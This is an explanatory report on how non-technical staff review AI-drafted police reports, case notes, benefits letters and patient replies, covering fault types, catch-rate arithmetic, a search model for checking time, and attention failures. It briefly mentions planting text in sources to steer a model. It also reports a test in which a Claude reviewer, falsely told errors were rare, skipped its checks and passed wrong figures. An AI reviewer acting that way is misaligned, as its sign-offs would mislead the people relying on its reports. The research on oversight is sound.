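# Human review of AI drafts by non-technical staff: what it catches and how to flag what matters

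## What reviewers of AI drafts are asked to do

In human review, a person reads a text that an AI system has written and decides whether anyone may use it. The text may be a case note, a police report, a reply to a patient, a benefits letter or a news story. It remains a draft until the reviewer approves, edits or rejects it. By approving it, or signing off, the reviewer takes responsibility for the content. The software usually records this sign-off as a click or a typed name. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and organisations that use them mostly cite human review as the safeguard.

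### From recording to courtroom

The *Draft One User Guide* (2026), published by Axon, an American maker of body cameras, describes the whole process of drafting a police report from recorded audio. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft by picking the recording, entering the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest, and choosing a length. The officer may also type or dictate extra details. The software then writes a narrative from the transcript and those details. It does not process the video, as the digital rights group EFF points out, so anything that nobody said aloud is missing unless the officer adds it. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the software leaves a placeholder in brackets.

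The officer previews the draft and either inserts it into the report or discards it. After inserting it, the officer edits it with the recording and its transcript on the same screen. A police department can turn on two additional checks. The first adds absurd sentences to the text, such as the guide's example about a spy network of trained squirrels, and the officer cannot submit the report until they are gone. These sentences are a crude form of seeded error, a known fault placed in the text on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it. The second check requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything.

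The officer signs off by typing a name under a statement. In the default wording, the officer confirms having reviewed the report in detail and vouches for it as "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". The software logs this as signing a "liability disclosure". A supervisor, who often was not at the scene, then reviews the report. The settings determine which records a reader can check it against. By default, a newly created user role can open transcripts but not the footage.

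AI drafts can affect people who never see the reviewer's screen. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes how changed text can affect a case in England and Wales. If a model adds content to a witness statement, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. If the defence spots an addition in a strong case, the witness loses credibility and the case may collapse. A defendant has little means of finding out which of these has happened. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI tools that describe police video, notes that the police hold the footage, outputs and logs, while defendants and complainants see them only through legal disclosure. It also notes that nobody can contest an AI-generated claim without knowing that an AI generated it. The tools in the study are experimental, but the same point applies to any draft that reaches a court.

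### Who the reviewer is

A non-expert reviewer knows the subject of the draft but has no technical or security training in AI. A cardiologist who checks a draft reply about chest pain is a non-expert reviewer, and so is a police sergeant who has read reports for twenty years. The cardiologist might spot a wrong dose at once, and the sergeant might spot an unlawful search. But neither has learned how the system goes wrong. For example, it can add a reason that the source doesn't give, or someone can plant text in a source document to steer what it writes.

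Experience with human writing may help reviewers less than one would hope. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that AI tends to make different mistakes from people, and that few officers have practice in correcting text someone else wrote. In a university exercise it describes, experienced officers missed many of the problems planted in reports. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-generated research, suggests a reason. Training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones they find hard to see. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, and the argument may apply less to case notes, which are easier to check than research papers. Employers have also done little to prepare reviewers. UK social workers are fully accountable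 for their use of AI tools but lack adequate training or guidance, according to *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, Information for Practice's summary of a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and data.

A reviewer's closeness to the source also matters, perhaps as much as training. At the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished stories, and the reporter who wrote each story checks them. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, observes that this reporter already knows the right answer, whereas an office worker checking a colleague's AI-written document must first find out what the right answer is.

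### The main settings

In social work, AI tools transcribe visits and meetings, and many also summarise them for the case record. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, reports that 85 UK local authorities were using one such tool last year, and that some social workers spend minutes checking its output while others spend hours. They had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts, among other errors.

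Police use is spreading more slowly. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, describes a "small but growing" number of departments in that state using AI for reports. Some products work from body-camera audio, while in others the officer types in the facts or answers questions aloud.

Clinicians in several large American health systems see an AI-drafted reply beneath a patient's message, and can send it, edit it or, as they often do, write their own. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three trials in working clinics, staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts, all written by GPT-4, now an old model. In a simulated test from the same review, about 7% of drafts to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

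In benefits advice, there is often another person between the reviewer and the public. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes Caddy, a tool for a British advice charity. An adviser types in a client's problem, Caddy drafts an answer from approved websites, a supervisor edits it and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and the adviser explains the approved answer to the client. In Colorado, an AI tool drafts questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and for their former employers, and adjudicators reword, delete or add to them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial there, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. The adjudicators rated the tool highly but worked no better or faster than colleagues without it.

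Newsrooms vary in how much they let AI write. Cleveland.com in Ohio has it turn reporters' notes into whole articles, which the reporter and a rewrite specialist both check. Its most common errors are in quotations, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

### What it takes to see a fault

A fault is anything that should have stopped a draft from going out: a false statement, an omission or a misleading slant. Reviewers will find it more useful to group faults by what they would need in front of them to notice each one than by these three kinds. In an invented example, a benefits office writes to tell a claimant, Ms Hart, that it is cutting her housing payment.

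An attentive reader can spot some faults from the draft alone. Ms Hart's letter is dated 3 March and gives her 30 days to appeal, but sets the deadline at 12 March. The best-known real example comes from Utah, where a film was playing in the background of a police recording and the resulting report described the officer turning into a frog. Such faults do little harm because they are easy to see.

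Other errors show only when the reviewer compares the draft with its source. According to the letter, the cut was made because Ms Hart "declined to provide" her payslips. The case notes record only that the office has no payslips, and nobody had asked her for any. The sentence is fluent and plausible, so a reviewer who does not open the notes has no reason to question it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University saw the same kind of error in a test. The AI's input recorded that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, with no reason given, but the report claimed that the victim had refused transport. The source can itself be a copy, however. If the transcription software got a name wrong, the draft will match the transcript, and only the recording will show the mistake.

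Other faults can be caught only with outside knowledge. Ms Hart's letter tells her to hand in her appeal at the Mill Street office, which closed last month. Her file still lists that address, so checking the letter against the file would not reveal the error, but a caseworker who knows the town would catch it. Some facts are unavailable to the caseworker too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the American food benefits programme, assumes that AI cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the case documents would rarely contain any sign of it. A person reading the same documents would have the same difficulty.

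The last kind appears only when someone compares many drafts. Ms Hart's letter suggests that she talk the decision over with her family before appealing. That advice is kind in a single letter, but suppose that across 400 letters about the same decision, women receive it four times as often as men. No single letter contains a false statement, and even a careful reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve each one. Parker raises this worry about social work summaries, where a mild but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assign such patterns to a separate layer of oversight, in which people examine outputs in aggregate over days or weeks rather than one draft at a time.

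Which category a fault belongs in depends partly on the reader. A prosecutor's office in Washington State described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A colleague who was there could correct that from memory, but a supervisor at the station would have to check the source.

### Counting catches and misses

Suppose the benefits office reviews 100 letters and 10 of them contain a fault. The numbers are invented.

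| | Reviewer corrects or rejects | Reviewer lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 6 (caught) | 4 (missed) | 10 |
| Sound drafts | 5 (false alarms) | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of drafts that contain a fault, here 10%. The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects or rejects, 6 out of 10 or 60%, and the other four are misses. A false alarm is a sound draft that the reviewer treats as faulty, which happened to 5 of the 90 sound letters, or about 6%. What matters most to the public is the residual fault rate, the share of all drafts that go out with a fault after review:

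residual fault rate = prevalence × (1 − catch rate) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

A reviewer can edit a draft without catching its errors. If they tidy the grammar of Ms Hart's letter but leave the wrong deadline in place, they have missed the error, even if changes appear in the log.

The same counts apply to a flag, which is a mark or message that directs the reviewer to a draft or passage that may be faulty. The food benefits simulation is based on the assumptions that one flag in five points to a nonexistent error and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they review. In the table, that would leave two faulty letters instead of four, but the 80% is an assumption, not a finding.

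In ordinary work an office sees only the totals in the table's bottom row, 11 drafts stopped and 89 let through. Splitting them into the rows above requires knowing which drafts were faulty, which the review was supposed to find out. People nonetheless read these totals as a measure of quality. Supervisors at Citizens Advice approved 80% of Caddy's answers, and Stanford Law School takes this to mean that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. DSIT's *Caddy*, the British government's page on the tool, describes the 80% a little more carefully, as good enough to pass on without revision. Likewise, Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, reports that advisers at a British debt charity found over 45% of more than 500 AI-drafted letters ready to send unchanged, with another 47% needing only minimal edits. Those letters may well have been good, but a reviewer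 who approved everything unread would produce an even higher figure.

Reviewers miss some errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes or to miss what it fails to point out. Accepting a wrong proposal is an error of commission, as when the caseworker sends the 12 March deadline because the draft contained it, or "corrects" a true figure because a flag marked it as suspect. An error of omission is the reviewer's failure to act because nothing prompted them, rather than the gap in the draft itself. For example, the letter leaves out a hardship payment that Ms Hart could claim, and the caseworker, seeing no flag, does not think of it. Some misses have other causes. People overlook mistakes in their colleagues' writing too, and nobody can notice a fault that the material before them does not reveal. Attributing misses to the machine's influence requires a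 comparison with how the same people do without it.

### Two jobs for one signature

Organisations want the sign-off to catch faults and to settle who is responsible for the text. By typing their name on Axon's form, an officer both confirms that they have reviewed the report and declares that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

A reviewer can have either job without the other. A caseworker who signs Ms Hart's letter becomes responsible for its advice to consult her family, but could not have found the pattern by reading that one letter, however carefully. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and so create an illusion of control. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, likewise says that in public benefits, oversight should in theory mean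 actual power to intervene in what the system does. A reviewer can sign a draft without having that power. Some laws now require a signed statement. Utah, as EFF notes, makes officers certify that they checked an AI-assisted report for accuracy.

An automated check can also catch faults without anyone taking responsibility for the text. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across the newsrooms that use the system. It catches many faults, but the journalists and editors are still responsible for the story.

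The public seems to care a great deal that a person checks AI output. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which 1,127 carers in England judged note-taking by hand, by AI alone and by AI with human review. According to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, people are quite happy with a digital scribe provided that a human checks the output, and strongly dislike having no human involved, especially in social care. The carers were responding to the presence of a reviewer and had no figures on how many errors reviewers catch.

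## How much checking the working day allows

Reading a draft takes less time than checking it against its source, and a heavy workload may leave time only for the reading.

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has 200 letters of 300 words each to approve in a seven-hour day, which allows 2.1 minutes per letter. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed a letter takes 1.26 minutes to read, which leaves about 50 seconds for checking. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to Education Progress, so someone reading at 175 would have 23 seconds left and someone reading at 300 would have 66.

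Those 50 seconds also have to cover opening the case file, making corrections and signing off, and they leave no time for breaks. A caseworker who used all 50 seconds for reading could read only about 200 words of case notes.

Records of conversations are much longer. If people talk at 150 words a minute, an hour-long home visit produces a transcript of 9,000 words, which takes 38 minutes to read. The transcript may also contain errors. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* evaluated a speech recognition system with an overall error rate of 10.3%. In about 60% of the errors, the system substituted one word for another, and two thirds of those wrong words sounded moderately to very similar to the right ones. If a wrong word also makes sense in context, a reviewer may have to play the recording to catch it, which takes as long as the conversation did.

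### Checking as a search

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for a hidden fault, using mathematics that US Navy researchers worked out in the 1940s. If a draft contains a fault, the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is about 2.718, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault in a draft that has one. Reviewers find faults fastest in the first minutes of checking, because they are more likely to spend each later minute on a draft whose fault they have already found.

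Lijo's illustrative value for κ is five minutes. A caseworker who has 0.84 minutes per letter would then catch about 15% of the faulty ones. If 10% of the letters contain a fault, as in the earlier example, then 20 of the 200 are faulty. The caseworker stops three and sends out 17, a residual fault rate of about 8.5%. The catch rate would rise to 44% if the office cut the workload to 100 letters a day, 76% at 50, and 96% at 25.

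These figures depend on the five-minute figure, which does not come from timing anyone checking benefits letters. The calculation also assumes that the caseworker notices nothing on the first read. But a caseworker might notice an impossible appeal deadline immediately, and if all 2.1 minutes count as searching, the catch rate rises to 34%. The lower rate suits faults that a caseworker can find only by checking the draft against the source, such as the false statement that Ms Hart "declined to provide" her payslips.

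### How long it pays to check

More checking catches more faults, but at some point the extra minutes cost more than they save. To find that point, Lijo assigns a cost to each outcome. A fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. A fault that they miss costs c minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. If q is the prevalence, the average cost of checking a draft and dealing with its faults, in minutes, is

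V + q × [catch rate × R + (1 − catch rate) × c]

Another minute of checking always costs a minute. How much it saves depends on the chance that the draft still contains a fault the reviewer hasn't found, which after V minutes is q × e^(−V/κ). The reviewer finds such faults at a rate of one per κ minutes of searching, and each find saves c − R minutes. So it pays to continue until

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

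At that point the chance of an unfound fault has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo calls q†. In the paper's example a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed fault costs 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI produces faulty drafts less often than that, checking doesn't pay. If it produces them more often, the best checking time is

V* = κ × ln(q/q†)

At a prevalence of 10%, this comes to 12.3 minutes per letter. With the initial read added, the caseworker could get through about 31 letters a day instead of 200, not counting time for repairs. The table gives results for other prevalences.

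| Prevalence | Best checking time | Catch rate | Residual fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

When the office buys a better AI system and prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, the caseworker saves 11.5 minutes per letter, but the last column shows that the public gets just as many faulty letters as before. This is because the caseworker stops checking once the chance of an unfound fault is down to 0.85%, and they reach that point sooner with better drafts. The residual fault rate improves only when prevalence falls below 0.85%, at which point the caseworker checks nothing and every fault goes out.

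If the caseworker still spent the old 12.3 minutes checking each letter after the improvement, a tenth as many faults would get out. In the model, though, the extra checking time would outweigh the benefit of preventing those faults.

The table also shows that a catch rate of 15% can be acceptable. Fifty seconds per letter is about right if 1% of the letters are faulty, but far too little if 10% are. The caseworker cannot tell from the queue how many letters are faulty, and the office would have to audit hundreds of them to be confident that it could stop checking.

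Making faults easier to find does lower the residual fault rate. Suppose the software linked each sentence of a letter to the line in the case notes it came from, and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes. At 10% prevalence, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the residual fault rate would halve. When prevalence is only just above q†, though, easier checking makes it worth checking for longer. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

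The best checking time also depends heavily on whose time the office counts. The 600 minutes may include days that a claimant spends on an appeal. If the office leaves out most of the harm by counting only an hour of its own staff's time for each missed fault, q† rises to 10%, and at a prevalence of 10% the best checking time is zero.

### Trusting the AI too much

So far the caseworker has known the true prevalence. Now suppose that it is 10% but they believe it is 1%. They check each letter for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the residual fault rate is 8.5% instead of 0.85%. They save about 12 minutes per letter, including the repairs they no longer make, but the additional faults add an average of 46 minutes per letter later on, a net loss of about 33.5 minutes.

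More generally, a reviewer who underestimates the prevalence by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, if they still check at all. With the same figures, a reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Trusting the AI too little is therefore much safer than trusting it too much, but a manager who measures only speed will prefer the reviewer who trusts it too much.

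A field experiment re-examined by Lijo offers some evidence of this pattern in people. Management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a prompting overview took 26.2 minutes on average, but only 60% were right. They may have trusted the AI too much or seen little reason to check when so little was at stake, and the published data fit either explanation.

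Lijo's own test used AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up each figure at a stated cost. In one part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo falsely told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% unverified but still looked up nothing.

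Over-trust made these reviewers faster and worse. But they didn't adjust their effort gradually, contrary to the formula for V*. In a separate part of the test, where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine of the figures in 96% of reviews. How people would behave is still unknown.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that each draft has at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and values everyone's time equally.

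The residual fault rate stays constant as prevalence changes only if the search formula has a particular shape, and other plausible shapes don't give this result. It also depends on the reviewer using all the time they set aside. If they stop at the first fault they find, the residual fault rate is 0.60% when prevalence is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more faults get through when drafts are better. The result about over-trust holds whatever the shape of the search formula. A reviewer who expects fewer faults will check for no longer than before and miss at least as many.

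According to the formula, a reviewer with unlimited time approaches a catch rate of 100% but never reaches it. A real check of a short document can be complete, as when Lijo's AI reviewers looked up all nine figures and missed nothing. But the caseworker could spend all day with Ms Hart's file and never learn from it that the Mill Street office has closed. The formula also assumes steady attention, which people struggle to keep up over 200 letters.

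### Two minutes or an hour

Social workers in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute took anything from minutes to hours to check records produced with AI transcription tools. The research covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, between spring and autumn 2025. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that works on social care law, some staff spent an hour carefully checking a record, while others, under extreme time pressure, skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case system. In a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the quick version as a two-minute process. Some of those who checked every line told the institute that the tool saved them no time.

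Nobody has measured κ for these records, but it is probably longer than for a one-page letter. If it were 20 minutes, a two-minute check would catch about 10% of faulty records and an hour's check about 95%, but the sign-off would look the same after either check.

The social workers could not say how many errors they missed. Bruff reported that none of them thought AI errors were getting into their own records, yet some had seen such errors in their colleagues' records. At least some of that confidence is probably misplaced. Their employers rarely knew how many errors were missed either, because most councils evaluated the tools by hours saved and not by the quality of the records.

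How a council uses the saved hours affects how much checking gets done. A pilot in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, found savings of up to nine hours a week on administration. Stephen Morgan, who runs the social work service there, told the same webinar that staff must edit every note and that managers carry out further quality checks. He has chosen not to fill the saved time with more cases, although he knows that some other areas have seen it as a chance to do so. Parker argues that councils should protect part of the time for reviewing. If they fill it with new cases instead, staff will have less time to check, but the result will look like a success in an evaluation that counts only hours.

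### When writing is quicker

Checking a draft saves time only if it is quicker than writing the text from scratch. This matters most for short texts such as replies to patients. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tested AI drafts on three sets of messages, in which the clinicians' own replies averaged between 53 and 70 words.

The study by Seegmiller and colleagues drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians at a large, mostly rural American health system. The researchers used nearly all of them to train models and ran the tests on sets of only 100 to 300 messages. An AI judge compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written, and worked out which sentences the clinician would have had to add or delete. No clinician actually edited a draft. The researchers combined the additions and deletions into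 a score from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model, did best with 0.26. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. The researchers conclude that a draft like this would cut editing by about a quarter.

Clinicians also scored low on this measure, at 0.24, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. They disagree a good deal about what to write, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong.

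One difference does look like a fault, however. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models, when given minimal guidance, did so in 2% of theirs. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's announcement of the study, gives an example. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have pointed to the missing question, so to notice it the physician had to think through the case, which is much of the work of writing a reply.

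According to the announcement, physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing their own messages, but the researchers have left measuring this to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that clinicians would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft's content. His colleagues say drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

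### Checking what you already know

At the Norwegian newspaper VG, AI makes suggestions on about 200 articles a day, and a person checks every one. Each reviewer there probably has less to check than the caseworker, because the 200 articles are the whole newspaper's output, the suggestions are short, and a second AI model filters them first.

Bergens Tidende, where reporters check AI summaries of their own stories, is a better comparison. The newspaper's development editor told Trattner that a reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check a summary, and three to five minutes to write one. About one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. An editor then spends another minute or two on it, so at their slowest, the two checks together take about as long as writing. These are one editor's estimates, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's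 research centre.

Still, it makes sense that the reporter is quick, since they can check the summary from memory without opening a file. They are also more likely to notice if something important is missing. In Lijo's model, this means a smaller κ. If the caseworker needed one minute on average to find a fault instead of five, the same 50 seconds per letter would catch 57% of faulty letters instead of 15%. A social worker who was at the visit has this advantage over a manager who wasn't. The rewrite specialist at Cleveland.com fact-checks articles based on other people's reporting, so has to rely on the reporters' notes or ask them.

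For contrast, Trattner cites two surveys of office workers. In one, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. In the other, employees spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the documents were longer than a news summary.

An organisation can also make the search shorter for people who weren't there. At Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Norway, an AI model repeatedly put quotations into its summary of minutes that contained none. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) reports that the invented quotations became less of a problem once the newspaper made the model check the quotations in its own answer. The newspaper also prefers fixed rules to generative AI wherever a task allows, and leaves the final decision to a person when a mistake would have serious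 consequences.

Reviewers benefit less from having been present if they start to trust the record over their own memory. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes a two-week trial in which four South Korean social workers used an AI scribe on home visits to older people. They found and corrected its errors as they re-entered the notes into their usual systems, and the scribe picked up information they had missed. But they also came to treat the recording and the AI's citations as a kind of authority against which they measured their own observations. Writing notes by hand may help to keep those observations fresh. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, cited in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), says time spent on notes can also be a chance to reflect on the case.

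## What repetition and rare errors do to attention

Lijo's formula assumes that the caseworker checks the 200th letter of the day as attentively as the first. In practice attention slips, and offices tend to call every slip fatigue, a word that covers four different problems.

The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at detecting them. This effect is called the vigilance decrement. Tiredness affects any kind of work, whereas the vigilance decrement is specific to keeping watch, and even well-rested people can show it. Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with people who watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

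Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. A caseworker who has clicked "approve" 5,000 times may give the next click less thought, even when rested. The low-prevalence effect is the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. It can appear even in someone who is rested and new to the job.

| Problem | What drives it | What a log of approvals would show |
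|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Long hours, lack of rest | Objections fall late in long shifts and recover after proper rest |
| Vigilance decrement | Time since the sitting began | Objections fall within each sitting, even early in the day, and recover after a short break |
| Habituation | Number of past approvals | Objections fall over weeks as approvals mount up, and breaks make little difference |
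| Low-prevalence effect | Rarity of faults | At the same hour and level of experience, the reviewer catches a smaller share of the faults in a queue that has fewer of them |

If a reviewer starts editing or rejecting fewer drafts, this suggests a change in the reviewer only if the quality of the drafts has stayed the same. Within a day, the office can make sure of this by putting the letters in random order. Over several weeks it is harder, because the AI may have improved, in which case fewer edits and rejections would be a good sign. An ordinary log cannot reveal the low-prevalence effect, because it does not record which letters had errors.

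### Two ways to miss more

If the caseworker starts to miss more faults, they may have become worse at telling faulty letters from sound ones, or they may be as good at it as ever but want stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, distinguishes between these two explanations.

Suppose each letter leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Sound letters arouse varying amounts, which form a bell curve, and faulty letters form a second bell curve further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the caseworker objects, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Both can be worked out from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

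d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the following invented case, 20 of the day's 200 letters are faulty, and only the criterion changes while sensitivity stays at 2.

| | Criterion 0 | Criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|
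| Catch rate | 84% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 2% |
| Faulty letters missed, out of 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound letters stopped, out of 180 | 29 | 4 |
| Total mistakes | 32 | 14 |

With the higher criterion, the caseworker makes less than half as many mistakes overall but sends out three times as many faulty letters. A manager who hears mostly about delays would think the reviewing had improved.

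A higher criterion can also be the sensible response to rare faults. If every mistake counts the same and q is the prevalence, the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′

With a sensitivity of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half the letters are faulty, 1.1 at a prevalence of 10% and 2.3 at 1%. At 1%, the caseworker would catch only about 10% of the faulty letters. But a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. If the office considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the formula becomes ln[(1 − q)/(100q)] / d′, and the best criterion at 1% falls to about 0. The caseworker would then catch 84% of faulty letters but also stop about 31 sound ones a day.

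The catch rate alone doesn't show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes this criticism of much vigilance research. The right remedy depends on which has changed. An office can lower the criterion by persuading the caseworker to object more readily, but this will also produce more false alarms. If sensitivity has dropped, the caseworker needs training, quicker access to the case notes, or something else that makes faults easier to recognise.

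### Hours, breaks and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they fall back on the easiest option, which for a reviewer is usually to approve. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session and recovered after a food break. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, tended to be heard just before a break.

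Breast cancer screening records offer a better test, because later diagnoses show which cancers the experts missed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) examined how 360 experts read the mammograms of nearly 1.07 million women. The share of cancers they found did not change over the 200 cases following a break of at least 20 minutes. The result was the same when the researchers counted only breaks of more than one hour or eight hours.

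The experts also became faster and more accurate as a sitting went on. They found the same share of cancers throughout, so they presumably raised fewer false alarms. That may explain an earlier result from England. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reported that, across more than 170,000 cases, seven readers recalled 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This drop in recalls would be an improvement, rather than a sign of waning attention, if the readers were only raising fewer false alarms.

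These results are evidence against the idea that every long run of decisions makes people careless, but they do not prove that a caseworker can read 200 letters without becoming less careful. The experts knew that lives depended on their work, and they may have taken a break when they felt their concentration slipping.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) offers a little evidence about AI-written text. Its participants judged whether news texts came from a person or an AI, and whether they were genuine or fake. After about 30 items, their accuracy fell and they called more of the texts fake. But the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, so few can have got that far. Those few became more suspicious, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers will start to approve everything.

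### Getting used to approving

Programmers who review AI-written code leave detailed public records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 of them through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI systems. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

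Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the AI more would have approved more but inspected just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who looks just as hard at better code will also find less to comment on. The code may have improved, since the AI systems received updates during the study and the researchers did not measure code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approvals much better than the calendar date did, which counts against that explanation, although the two are hard to separate because both increase with every review. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in how reviewers of AI code behaved, but no decline in the language of their reviews.

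In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used known defects so they could tell whether people missed any. They began by interviewing 12 regular AI users. One had stopped checking a tool once it seemed to do a good job. Another had started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds when it added up a customer's bill.

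Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the next three. In 65 of 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic check, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

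A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and participants did about equally well on silent defects before (39%) and after (40%) seeing a visible failure. This is only weak evidence that one good draft may be enough to restore a reviewer's trust.

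### When targets are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

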